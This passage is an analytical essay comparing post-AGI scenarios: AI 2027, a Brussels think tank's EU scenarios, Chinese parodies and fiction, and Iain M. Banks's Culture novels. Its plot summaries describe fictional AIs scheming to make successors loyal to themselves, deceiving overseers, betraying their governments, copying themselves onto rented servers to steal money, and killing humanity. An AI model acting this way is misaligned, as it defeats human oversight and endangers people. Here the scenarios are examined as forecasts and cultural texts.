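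The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew partly on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, according to its web edition. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of AGI. Play begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercises can show what such people think would happen next, but not whether an American company would be ahead or whether China would steal its work, because the rules set both in advance. An official from Beijing might also play the Chinese side differently.

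Rodriguez and Cox wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that millions of people had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, recommended it. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column in The Star, called it a "rigorously researched" piece of science fiction. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained why the scenario contains so much invented detail. He said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a specific one is still worth working out, even if it is unlikely.

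The year in the title was the team's most likely date for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2026 the team moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The date is therefore harder to dismiss than it was a year ago, but the update has no bearing on whether the story's politics are right.

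### Two votes of six to four

The same events lead up to both endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. China centralizes its AI research around a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers discover the plan, a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

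In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that wins the trust of nearly everyone in Washington. America and China build terrifying arsenals, then agree to hand their security to a jointly designed AI, but this AI actually serves the two countries' existing, untrustworthy AI systems. For a while, most diseases are curable, poverty is over, people receive a luxurious basic income and the Dow Jones is above one million. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

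In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English so people can check its thinking. The President merges rival American projects into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By April 2028, a series of safer models has led to Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its makers want. DeepCent's AI does not do what its makers want, and it secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 agrees and tells the White House.

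*AI 2027* recommends neither its race ending nor its slowdown ending. It calls the slowdown a best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck and with "virtuous people winning power struggles". In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reader at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, found only the race ending realistic. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two outcomes as extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". The team points to a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, for a future it does want, in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a ban on runaway AI progress and spread the technology's power widely.

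The slowdown ending therefore reveals little about the future the forecasters want, but it is good evidence of what they expect and leave unexplained. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that most people in this ending are eventually far better off than they would have expected in 2025.

### Culture or power

The slowdown ending may project American culture onto the world, since American institutions decide everything and other countries become democracies. Or it may reflect who has the chips, the leading companies and the strongest armed forces, in which case a careful forecaster in Nairobi would write much the same story. Neither explanation fits every part of the ending.

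The team bases the American lead on computing power, so the premise is not a cultural default. In the story's August 2027, American companies own 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, figures the team took from its own forecast of chip production and distribution. The team also defended the American advantage in a separate post, "Why America Wins", which Alexander lists in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*.

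Given that lead, power also explains who sits on the Oversight Committee. After the merger it has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and the full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules. AI 2027 doesn't present American government as an ideal here. It says Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain earlier because they are too slow, too divided and too poorly informed. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President talks vaguely of experts and technocrats, rejects his opponent's proposal to put Congress in charge, and wins the election.

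The cultural defaults of AI 2027 show in how it imagines the committee losing power. Its appendix "So who rules the future?" considers two possibilities. The committee could keep control indefinitely, perhaps behind a show of elections. Or some members could alert Congress, which would demand a share, and control might then return to the public. The appendix expresses the hope that in a larger group more people would "care about outsiders". Every step of this second path depends on American institutions. People abroad must rely on the kindness of whoever wins in Washington, and AI 2027 doesn't consider whether a foreign government or an international body could bargain for a share.

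The committee asks its AI whether the rules could balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. Its members then "mostly try to avoid" the question. AI 2027 thus makes the question of whose interests count part of its plot, rather than assuming an answer by default. The narrow answer still appears when Safer-4 promises to help fill the universe with colonies "populated by Americans and their allies".

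In AI 2027, both American parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job, and some people take makeshift government work. The money comes from taxing, or perhaps nationalising, the AI companies. People who already own AI shares become billionaires or trillionaires. AI 2027 gives poor countries one sentence, in which poverty ends "thanks to UBI [universal basic income] and foreign aid". It doesn't say who pays for the aid, who sets the amount, or what happens to a country that quarrels with the donor.

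Chip ownership explains why the money starts out in America, but not why the rest of the world receives it as aid. The cultural reading fits that better, although brevity may be part of the reason. The survival of wages, shares and private property is easier to defend, because the passage describes 2029, one year after superintelligence, and AI 2027 forecasts much deeper changes by about 2035.

AI 2027 draws its details of daily life from American culture. Peter Thiel gets his flying car, and the goods that stay scarce are things "like penthouses in Manhattan". The government mostly leaves people to cope by themselves. Many become consumers and are "happy enough", while others choose religion or "hippie-style" anti-consumerism. For most people the "saving grace" is a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which answers questions about their life plans. Families appear only in a footnote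 about whether parents may use AI to make sure their children never lose their faith.

This is the independent self, and it doesn't follow from any distribution of chips. The other two values that critics look for, consumerism and libertarianism, fit the forecast less well. AI 2027 describes consumer abundance with distaste, as an "opium haze" of entertainment. A state that merges private companies, runs a superintelligent surveillance system and pays most people's income is far from libertarian.

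It takes both explanations to account for China's fate in AI 2027. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out, the Communist Party's AI sabotages the crackdown, and a "bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" leads to elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences have planned this for years. "Similar events" follow in other countries, which join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control".

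The Chinese government falls in the story because an AI that has betrayed it controls its computers, but that doesn't explain why elections follow. AI 2027 gives no reason for Safer-4 to let Chinese voters choose instead of installing a puppet state, which was an option in the 2028 bargain. The protesters have no names or demands, so readers have to assume that people freed from the Party would want to elect their leaders. Perhaps they would, but AI 2027 doesn't argue for it. It does recognize the danger of such a coup, which its appendix cites as a model for how the committee could end democracy in America without violence.

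The rest of the world mostly watches. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't see the best models, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only those released outside the company. European leaders accuse America of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits demanding a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but this has no visible effect on the plot. By February 2028 the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily, recognizing their growing irrelevance".

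Some countries other than the United States and China would have larger roles in AI 2027 if it consistently tied influence to chips. If American companies have 70% of the computing power and China 10%, the remaining 20% is twice China's share, although many owners would have to pool it. Taiwan's small role is stranger, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips in the story and both superpowers plan around a possible invasion, yet no Taiwanese official or executive makes a decision. In August 2028 factories switch to making chips that can run only approved AI. Many of those factories would be in Taiwan, but AI 2027 doesn't mention anyone asking Taiwan. Since Taiwan doesn't lack power in the story, its absence from these decisions probably comes from the scenario's narrow focus on Washington and Beijing.

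### What Chinese readers made of it

The scenario reached Chinese websites within a day. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a thread on it drew about 155,000 views, and many commenters complained of an anti-China bias. One asked why former OpenAI staff would hate China when, by the commenter's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of the company. Others called the forecast semi-science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. In a more technical answer, one user placed it in an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI and doubted its assumptions about how hard AI is to control.

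The complaint about bias is partly right. In the story, China mainly steals, nationalises and trusts an AI that betrays it. But the Americans behave no better. They attack DeepCent's computers, ask the Pentagon for plans to strike Chinese data centres and turn down Chinese approaches about arms control. In the race ending, China's leader is frightened enough to offer "unprecedented concessions" for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders reply, "Why stop when we are winning?"

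AI 2027 contains almost no Chinese idea of a good future. The closest it comes is the Chinese leader's wish to avoid "American post-industrial decadence", which he soon gives up to join the AI race. China's official published plans for AI have little influence on the plot.

Chinese news sites mostly avoided the scenario's account of China. An article on Sina Finance and The Paper reproduced the timeline but left out every entry about China. A video walkthrough on Bilibili covered most of the early rivalry but omitted the 2030 protests. A columnist on Tencent News kept the entry in which China wakes up to AGI in mid-2026, and joked that China was already awake. One blogger retold the theft and the threat to Taiwan fairly fully, and called the scenario science fiction in the title.

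Self-censorship is the most likely reason for these gaps, since people in China could open the scenario's website without special software. Few writers there could safely say in public what they thought of the coup or the elections, so the published complaints concentrate on the arms race and are an incomplete record of what these writers thought.

### Forecasts from outside the United States

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for European Union policymakers. It was written at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and came out in July 2025, three months after *AI 2027*. American companies lead here too. In the "Big AI" scenario, three of them control about 85% of the world market for advanced systems by mid-2027, and European capabilities lag 12 to 18 months behind despite huge public investment.

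The dangers in the plot, however, differ from those in *AI 2027*, where the allies' main grievance is that America keeps its best models from them. The fear in Brussels is that Europe will have the models but be unable to regulate the companies that sell them. In the "Silicon Blackmail" ending, the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, and the three companies warn that they may leave. European businesses depend on them too heavily to take the risk, so the Union weakens the rules in return for minor concessions, and its officials present the compromise as a victory.

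"Licensed Utopia" is the closest comparison to the slowdown ending. An AI called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its maker shuts it down. The theft is small, but it frightens governments into cooperating. After years of negotiation, the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that requires companies to have a licence to build the most advanced systems. Licensed companies pay a 25% AI tax, which the member countries share according to population and development needs. A supermajority of members must approve any increase in how powerful the models may be. The International Atomic Energy Agency enforces the rules, and China's political system stays as it is.

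Under the treaty, poor countries receive money by formula and vote on the rules, so they have a claim to the money instead of depending on a donor, as they do with foreign aid. The change is limited, because the story names no poor country and gives none a part in the negotiations. People who refuse AI also fare better. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, they lose out to rivals who use it, and colleagues call them luddites and dinosaurs. In the Brussels story, they hold gatherings without technology and support businesses with human staff, and their numbers grow into the millions and they influence European policy.

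The two teams knew each other's work. The AI Futures Project thanks Daan Juijn, one of the Brussels authors, as a reviewer, and the Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team and similar projects. Their agreement that American companies will lead is therefore weaker evidence for the explanation from power than it would be if the teams had had no contact. This contact also makes it harder to attribute their difference over treaties to separate social circles.

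The difference may still come from the readership and the genre. A story in which regulators succeed is useful to people who write regulations. The Centre for Future Generations writes in *The future of AI* that it also chose its scenarios partly as "diverse jumping-off points" for planning, whereas Kokotajlo's team aimed for predictive accuracy. The governments of smaller powers have taken up this kind of planning too. Britain's Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help policymakers prepare, and Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the work behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

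A Chinese scenario from February 2026 changes far more, though it is a parody about jobs and markets and does not involve AGI. Citrini Research, an American firm, had published a memo imagining a crash in 2028 after AI replaced office workers, and shares in technology and finance companies fell sharply when it appeared. Two days later Bob Chen, a venture capitalist and former economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, posted a reply, *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* (Chen, 2026), on his WeChat blog. In it, American unemployment is 10.2% while China is almost unaffected.

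China's inefficiency protects it from disruption by AI. Leaders make decisions face to face in unrecorded meetings, which leaves AI no records to use. Only about 30 million people, under 4% of the workforce, do the competitive private-sector office work that AI threatens, while more than 120 million work in manufacturing. The big apps block one another's software, and AI agents can't access the information inside them. By 2028 China is exporting vast quantities of cheap AI services, and Washington accuses it of supplying "intellectual weapons".

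| Question | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Brussels, "Licensed Utopia" | Chen's China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts? | Americans first, each with a personal adviser | People in treaty countries, including families and communities | Workers who keep their jobs |
| How do people get what they need? | Basic income, shares and foreign aid | Wages, then large-scale redistribution and a shared AI tax | Jobs in factories, state bodies and services |
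| Who governs? | An American committee, then a US-led world government | National governments bound by a treaty | The same leaders as before |
| Who is missing or only receives help? | Taiwan and poor countries | Poor countries as negotiators | Almost everyone outside China and the United States |

The scenario written in Brussels differs from the Berkeley one most in its plot. Its leading companies are still American, and its values shift mainly towards rules and shared revenue. Chen's version also changes the protagonists to officials, estate agents and food couriers. His values are harder to judge because he mocks the habits that save the country. He also makes his living backing Chinese companies that sell abroad, and such companies do very well in his story.

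## Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and their readers in AI companies

In the futures that Amodei, Altman and *AI 2027* describe, money and private property remain for at least the first years after AGI. Several leaders of AI companies also admire the Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. The novels follow a galactic civilisation of about thirty trillion people that has no money or private property, and where superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything.

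The Culture isn't Earth's future. Its founders came from seven or eight other humanoid species and formed a loose federation thousands of years before the stories begin. In the novella *The State of the Art*, a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977 and decides to leave it alone.

### A society without money or laws

Banks (1994) explained the Culture's design in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that his friend Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup. He argued from the conditions of life in space. On a planet, a state can surround and besiege rebels. A ship or artificial habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient, so its people can break away, and a government that attacks them may destroy the thing it wants to control. States and corporations therefore lose power over them. But the people on board depend on one another and on their machines to stay alive, so they learn to share. Banks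 summarized the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". He thought this would happen in the long run whatever kind of society the settlers came from.

Banks also believed that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market. He argued that markets treat the suffering of conscious beings no differently from a pile of unused material. He conceded that no planned economy so far had closely involved ordinary citizens in setting its goals, which he considered essential. In the Culture, machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, and people work only as a hobby. Goods are free and durable enough that a family may hand down an aircraft for generations.

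The Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, and a murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the killer for life to prevent another murder. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and everyone affected, including conscious machines, has one vote. A Mind usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Starships don't need a human crew, and Banks gives the people aboard a status somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites".

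Citizens live for about 350 to 400 years. They can change sex over the course of a year, release drugs from their own glands and switch off pain. They may leave the Culture, but they then lose access to its technology.

In a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, Banks said that he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism. He asked which part of "not having private property" readers had missed if they took the Culture for a libertarian ideal. He described its people as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and admitted that he probably endorsed their point of view too much.

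The four questions have fairly clear answers in the Culture novels. The good of every conscious being counts, whether human or machine, and it consists largely of freedom, pleasure and interesting things to do. An automated economy gives people what they need for free. They govern themselves by referendum but depend on the Minds, which are far cleverer than they are, to carry out the results. Banks relies on the Minds' good character more than on any means of removing them.

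The people who only receive help live outside the Culture, in poorer civilisations. The Culture's Contact branch studies these civilisations and sometimes intervenes in them. Banks wrote that the Culture's humans need Contact's good works to feel "vicariously useful", so other people's poverty gives the Culture some of its sense of purpose.

### What AI leaders take from the novels

The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries* counted Banks among the technology industry's favourite writers. Boucher and McAvan (2026) collected statements about him by some of the industry's leaders in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, called the novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" in statements they date to 2018 and 2023. In 2020 he said the series showed how the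 universe would look once humanity had built AI and lived alongside it.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, described himself in June 2018 as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He also named three of SpaceX's floating landing platforms after Banks's starships, according to Nautilus. Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon once planned a television adaptation of the Culture, called Banks "a huge personal favourite". Mark Zuckerberg chose Banks's *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015.

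Dario Amodei made the most detailed use of the novels in his October 2024 essay. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a Culture citizen named Gurgeh travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated game. A player's style reflects his values, and Gurgeh beats the emperor at the game. Amodei compares the Culture's principles to his own and concludes that the Culture's values "are a winning strategy".

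Boucher and McAvan's account of these statements is useful but not always exact. They say Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because AI cuts short competition and violence. In his essay, Amodei instead attributes their success to common intuitions about fairness and cooperation, on which he also bases his case for democracy. Boucher and McAvan also list Sam Altman among the declared admirers, but their evidence is that commentators often compare OpenAI's vision with the Culture. Altman's admiration is therefore much less well documented than that of Hassabis, Musk or Amodei.

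Hassabis values the books' picture of people and machines living together, Amodei the victory of cooperation, and Musk the anarchism and the ships' names. None of them mentions the abolition of money in these remarks, but most of the remarks are only a sentence or two long, so the omission proves little about Hassabis or Musk. In his essay, Amodei does consider an economy in which AI systems hand out resources, which is closer to Banks than anything Musk says about the novels.

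The staff of AI laboratories may read differently from their bosses. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in Britain about the books they read for pleasure. The paper identifies six areas in which literature plays a role: choosing research topics, choosing a career, forming a community, explaining science to the public, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together. The last is the most directly relevant to post-AGI scenarios.

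Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard presented this as a pilot study and combined the interviews with existing evidence on each area. They offered the six areas as the basis for a classification, not as a measure of how often fiction changes anyone's work. Twenty people in one country can't represent the whole field, and people often misjudge what influenced them. Someone who already wants to build intelligent machines is also more likely to read a novel about them.

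### The charge of selective reading

In Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), Ali Rıza Taşkale, a social scientist at Roskilde University in Denmark, argues that technology leaders take the machines from science fiction but not the politics. His main examples come from writers other than Banks. In January 2026 Musk told Pentagon leaders that he wanted to "make Star Trek real", though the society in *Star Trek* has given up money and militarism. Zuckerberg renamed his company after the Metaverse in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, a satire in which corporate franchises have replaced the government. Peter Thiel cites Robert Heinlein's novel about a free society on the Moon, whose inhabitants are transported prisoners and their descendants.

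Taşkale calls this habit "reactionary futurism", the use of science fiction's look to advance anti-democratic projects. He thinks the novels make certain ambitions easier to think of and defend, but he doesn't think they caused the projects.

The historian Jill Lepore makes a similar charge in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. She writes that Silicon Valley reads science fiction as technical writing, like assembly instructions. The passage appears in 凤凰网's *《大西洋月刊》：马斯克、蒂尔 、阿尔特曼如何误读了科幻小说* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Atlantic*'s review. In Scientific American's interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she borrows Ted Chiang's argument that a robot pursuing one goal without pity resembles a modern corporation, so executives who fear such robots have failed to recognize their own companies in them. She says these men read Heinlein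 and Isaac Asimov but never read Chiang, Octavia Butler or Ursula Le Guin.

Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* extends the complaint to the Culture novels, arguing that Musk is at best a "bad fan" of Banks.

The charge is strongest when a leader cites a work in support of something it plainly opposes, as Musk did with *Star Trek* at the Pentagon. It is weaker when critics assume that a novel has one correct lesson. *How Silicon Valley Billionaires Use Sci-Fi to Rule* (Taşkale, 2025) describes Asimov's *Foundation* series as imagining a civilisation "guided by a scientific elite". In 2026 Taşkale praised the same series as a work of "democratic imagination". The earlier description is at least as accurate, because the scholars he now admires secretly adjust people's minds to keep history on course. If Taşkale can read *Foundation* both ways,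 Musk's reading of it is hard to dismiss as a simple mistake.

Reading better books may not solve the problem either. Taşkale recommends Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy as a democratic alternative, but Boucher and McAvan list it among the books that Musk has recommended.

### What the novels themselves allow

Walter (2026) points out in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks* that Banks's Culture is a utopia, so a reader who wants to build it hasn't mistaken a warning for a plan, unlike the technology company in a popular joke that proudly builds the "Torment Nexus" from a novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Walter still thinks Musk's social class prevents him from seeing the rest of what Banks was describing.

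Readers can also admire an imagined world without sharing its author's politics. The critic Paul Graham Raven began rereading all of Banks's science fiction in November 2026 to find out why both left-wing fans and "market-fundamentalist titans" love it. In *cultural critique commencing*, Raven sets aside Banks's own beliefs and looks at the text. He starts from Alan Jacobs's essay in The New Atlantis, *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, which describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale. If Jacobs is right, both groups of fans respond to the same ideal of personal freedom, and Raven suspects that both are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to think.

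Raven's approach defends Hassabis well, since he praised the novels' picture of AI and made no claim about their economics. It is a weaker defence of anyone who calls the Culture libertarian, because the novels also depict a society without money or property. The free-market Adam Smith Institute nevertheless sides with Musk and Bezos against their critics in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*.

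The novels' plots provide a more uncomfortable defence of these readers. Most of the novels take place at the Culture's edges, where a secret section of Contact called Special Circumstances manipulates less advanced societies for their own good. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) calls it the "dirty tricks section". In *The Player of Games*, Special Circumstances manoeuvres Gurgeh into making the journey and hides from him that its purpose is to bring down the empire. Amodei's example of cooperation defeating competition is therefore also a covert operation, planned by superintelligent machines against a government they consider cruel. The coup that ends Communist rule in China in *AI 2027* closely resembles it.

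Boucher and McAvan argue that such plots appeal to technology leaders because they excuse harm now for the sake of abundance later. They also think the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf. This is an interpretation of the books' appeal, and Hassabis, Amodei and Musk do not mention Special Circumstances in the remarks quoted above. But there is clearly material for such a reading. Banks told Roberts that he first invented the Culture as an employer for a mercenary, because he wanted him to be on the side of the good guys. The Culture had to be able to prove, with statistics, that it generally did the right thing "even when it interfered without permission".

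Banks gave the Culture doubts about intervening in other civilisations. It discourages immigration because it looks like disguised colonialism, and Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into small copies of the Culture. A faction left when the majority voted for war. The books do contain successful operations, but a reader who remembers only those leaves out these doubts.

### A socialist utopia of free individuals

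The Culture weakens the claim that AI leaders can imagine only a market society, since their favourite utopia has no private property and its author despised libertarianism. Banks also contrasts its durable goods with the developed world's habit of replacing cars and gadgets every few years, so it isn't quite a picture of consumer abundance. But people can admire the Culture without adopting its socialism, as Musk did when he named a SpaceX landing platform after one of its spaceships while still owning the company.

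The independent self, however, is as prominent in the Culture as in Amodei's essay. Citizens choose their bodies, their sex, their homes and often the time of their deaths, and Banks states that nothing is compulsory. Most live in mixed-age groups with plenty of aunts, uncles and cousins, and a full Culture name includes the person's birthplace, family and childhood house. But he describes the family ties as loose, and a person can leave without owing anyone anything. He treats religion as superstition that a rational civilisation has outgrown. His argument about life in space supports sharing air and machinery, but it doesn't explain why people who live that way should stop praying or obeying their grandparents, so those parts of the Culture look much more like cultural defaults.

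Banks's belief that space would produce this society from any starting point resembles Amodei's belief that a good future is "overdetermined". In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) recalls a friend who explained the Culture by describing the street dogs of Thailand. She told him that if dogs of any breed are released, their descendants all look like the same universal dog within a couple of generations. In this comparison, one kind of society is the natural state of all the others. Banks was more candid about where his own ideas came from. He called himself, among other things, British, European and "what you might call Western". He described the Culture's invented language as free from cultural bias, but added that it also encouraged rational and humane thought, and so was "not really culturally neutral at all".

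"Silicon Valley" is also too narrow a name for the source of these ideas. Banks wrote in Scotland and Hassabis works in London, but they share a language and a genre with the Californians. Banks created the Culture partly in reaction to American science fiction, which he found too right-wing, but he wanted to keep its energy and optimism. He had also read Moravec's *Mind Children* and was "quite impressed". The genre's readers are more widely spread than its best-known authors. For example, a Kenya-based team in a later worldbuilding contest listed the Culture among its references.

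## Chinese science fiction and official Chinese visions of AI

Many Chinese science fiction writers also grew up with British and American stories. Chen Qiufan's early favourites included Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and *Blade Runner*, according to a profile in Wired (2021), and he later worked in advertising at Baidu and in marketing at Google. If writers like him imagine different futures from those of Banks or Amodei, the difference is unlikely to come from what they read.

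AGI plays little part in the Chinese texts below. They deal mostly with what happens to people once machines do much of the physical work, or once a few owners control the machines. Post-AGI scenarios raise the same questions about income and power, so comparing them is still useful. But a Chinese text may omit a topic only because its author was writing about something else.

### A city that rations time

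Hao Jingfang's novelette *Folding Beijing*, which Uncanny Magazine published in English, won a Hugo Award in 2016. In the story, Beijing has two sides, and every 24 hours the buildings fold up and the ground turns over so that three populations can use the same land at different times. First Space has one side for a full day, starting at six in the morning. Second Space then has the other side until ten at night, and Third Space has it from ten until six. When their turn is over, people lie in sealed beds that put them to sleep with gas.

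| Space | Population | Hours in each 48-hour cycle | Average hours a day | Share of population | Share of all hours lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 million | 24 | 12 | 6% | 13% |
| Second | 25 million | 16 | 8 | 31% | 43% |
| Third | 50 million | 8 | 4 | 63% | 43% |

The hero, Lao Dao, is 48 and has lived his whole life in Third Space, so he has spent only eight years out of bed. A First Space resident of the same age has had 24, including some ordinary sleep. Lao Dao sorts rubbish, as 20 million others do, for 10,000 yuan a month. He risks prison to carry a love letter to First Space because he wants to pay for a good kindergarten for Tangtang, a foundling he is raising. The woman who receives the letter works half days and earns ten times his monthly wage in a week.

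Lao Ge, who grew up in Third Space and now organises official events in First Space, explains that automation led to this arrangement. As wages rose and machines became cheaper, factories and farms replaced their workers, and output and unemployment both grew. Laws to protect workers made them more expensive to employ, which gave firms more reason to replace them. Europe shared out the remaining work by shortening everyone's hours, but Lao Ge thinks this weakened its economy. Beijing shortened the time that poor people spend awake, then found them jobs at night. Another advantage, he says, is that the poor hardly notice inflation, because the money the government prints goes to people who can get loans.

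The waste workers' jobs are not even necessary. At a banquet for the city's fiftieth anniversary, Lao Dao overhears a proposal to dissolve all the waste in a chemical solvent, with no workers. The city's leader refuses because tens of millions of people would lose their jobs, and his secretary remarks that others have suggested similar technology before. Bob Chen's 2026 parody, in which inefficiency saves China from an AI crisis, treats the same idea as comedy, while Hao shows how it harms the people whose jobs the government protects.

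Hao based the scene on a real conversation. In *Hao Jingfang*, an interview in Uncanny Magazine, she recalls a conference where someone proposed sorting Beijing's rubbish automatically. An official replied that the rubbish all went to a place in Hebei Province, where it gave tens of thousands of people work. Hao calls this mixture of compassion and indifference "paternalistic" and expects it to continue in Chinese government. She knew such officials through her job at a foundation set up by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet, which she describes in *I Want to Write A History of Inequality*, an essay also in Uncanny Magazine.

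The leaders in *Folding Beijing* count people as employment figures, while Lao Dao cares most about a child and Lao Ge about his two elderly parents. People buy what they need with their wages, during the hours the city allows them. Officials govern, and no character mentions voting. One official delays the turning of the ground so that staff can finish stuffing folders, then reverses it so that a colleague can fetch a data key. The closing ground traps Lao Dao's leg. The pictures of Beijing shown at the anniversary banquet include both sides of the city but not Lao Dao's workplace. He watches, hoping to see even a few seconds of workers laying bricks, as his father did.

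### *Vagabonds* and *The Wages of Humanity*

Hao's novel *Vagabonds*, published in Chinese in 2016, compares two economies in 2201. According to *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Vagabonds by Hao Jingfang* (2020), Mars gives everyone a basic income, an assigned home and a lifelong place in a professional workshop, while Earth has a kind of ultra-capitalism based on intellectual property. Martians share their creative work through a central archive, which *The Struggle for Synthesis* (Stacy, 2021) describes as the foundation of their collective economy.

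In Hao Jingfang's novel *Vagabonds*, a group of young Martians comes home after five years of study on Earth and no longer fits in. One of them is Luoying, the granddaughter of the consul who rules Mars. She learns that each generation of Martians has rebelled against the one before. Eko, a film-maker from Earth, sees Mars's shared archive of creative work as a cure for his planet's obsession with private property, but he fails to interest anyone on Earth in using it. Publishers Weekly noted that Hao vilifies neither society. In one scene, a Martian boy accuses Earth of making up desires, and a boy from Earth replies that Mars suppresses them.

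Luoying thinks that buying clothes on Earth and designing them on Mars satisfy the same need. People on both planets "want to live their own lives, to find out who they are". That is close to a definition of the independent self, and Hao applies it to collectivist Mars as well.

Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, imagines property without limits in his 2005 story "The Wages of Humanity". The world's richest people hire an assassin to kill the three poorest, according to the publisher's summary on Risingshadow. Humans from another planet are about to take over Earth, and they will keep everyone at the standard of living of Earth's poorest people. The rich are giving their money away to raise that standard, and anyone who refuses the money keeps it low.

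One of the invaders tells the assassin how his people lost their own planet. Education had once allowed poor children to rise. Then engineers found a way to put knowledge directly into the brain, the rich bought it, and the poor could never catch up. Wealth became more concentrated until one person, the Last Capitalist, owned everything and had robots to protect it. Everyone else had to pay even for air, and recycled their own bodies for raw materials, until he drove them out.

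Property owners have always needed other people as guards, and guards can change sides. Liu's Last Capitalist has robots instead, so he doesn't face this risk. His planet shares two features with libertarian governance, secure private property and little redistribution, but people who leave it are in effect evicted. Only his good counts there, and no one else on the planet has a part in its government.

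### *AI 2041* and life after scarcity

Kai-Fu Lee is a Beijing venture capitalist who was born in Taiwan, studied in the United States and once ran Google's business in China. He wrote *AI 2041* (2021) with Chen Qiufan. Each of its ten chapters combines a story by Chen with an essay by Lee on the technology in the story. The stories' settings include Mumbai, Lagos, Seoul and San Francisco.

The closing story, "Dreaming of Plenitude", takes place in Brisbane. Machines have made necessities cheap, and the Australian government gives citizens a Basic Life Card that covers food, housing, transport and health care. A second system, Moola, rewards people for helping others and belonging to a community. It is meant to replace the sense of worth people used to get from jobs, but people start to compete for Moola. The main characters are Keira, a young Aboriginal woman, and Joanna, the elderly marine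 ecologist she looks after.

Lee relates the two systems to the American psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, with the card at the bottom and Moola higher up. He expects cheap clean energy and automated production to make scarcity-based economics obsolete. He doubts that AI will match the full range of human thought by 2041.

*AI 2041* is a test of the commercial explanation, under which a Chinese investor in AI should write much as an American one does. Like Altman, Lee promises abundance, and the book's Moola resembles Whuffie, the reputation currency that Amodei considered. But Lee and Chen make a government responsible for distribution, name the scheme it would use and show that scheme going wrong, while Altman leaves the new social contract to develop by itself. Nationality explains these differences poorly, because Lee made his career in both China and the United States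 and the book is for readers around the world.

### The AI Plus plan

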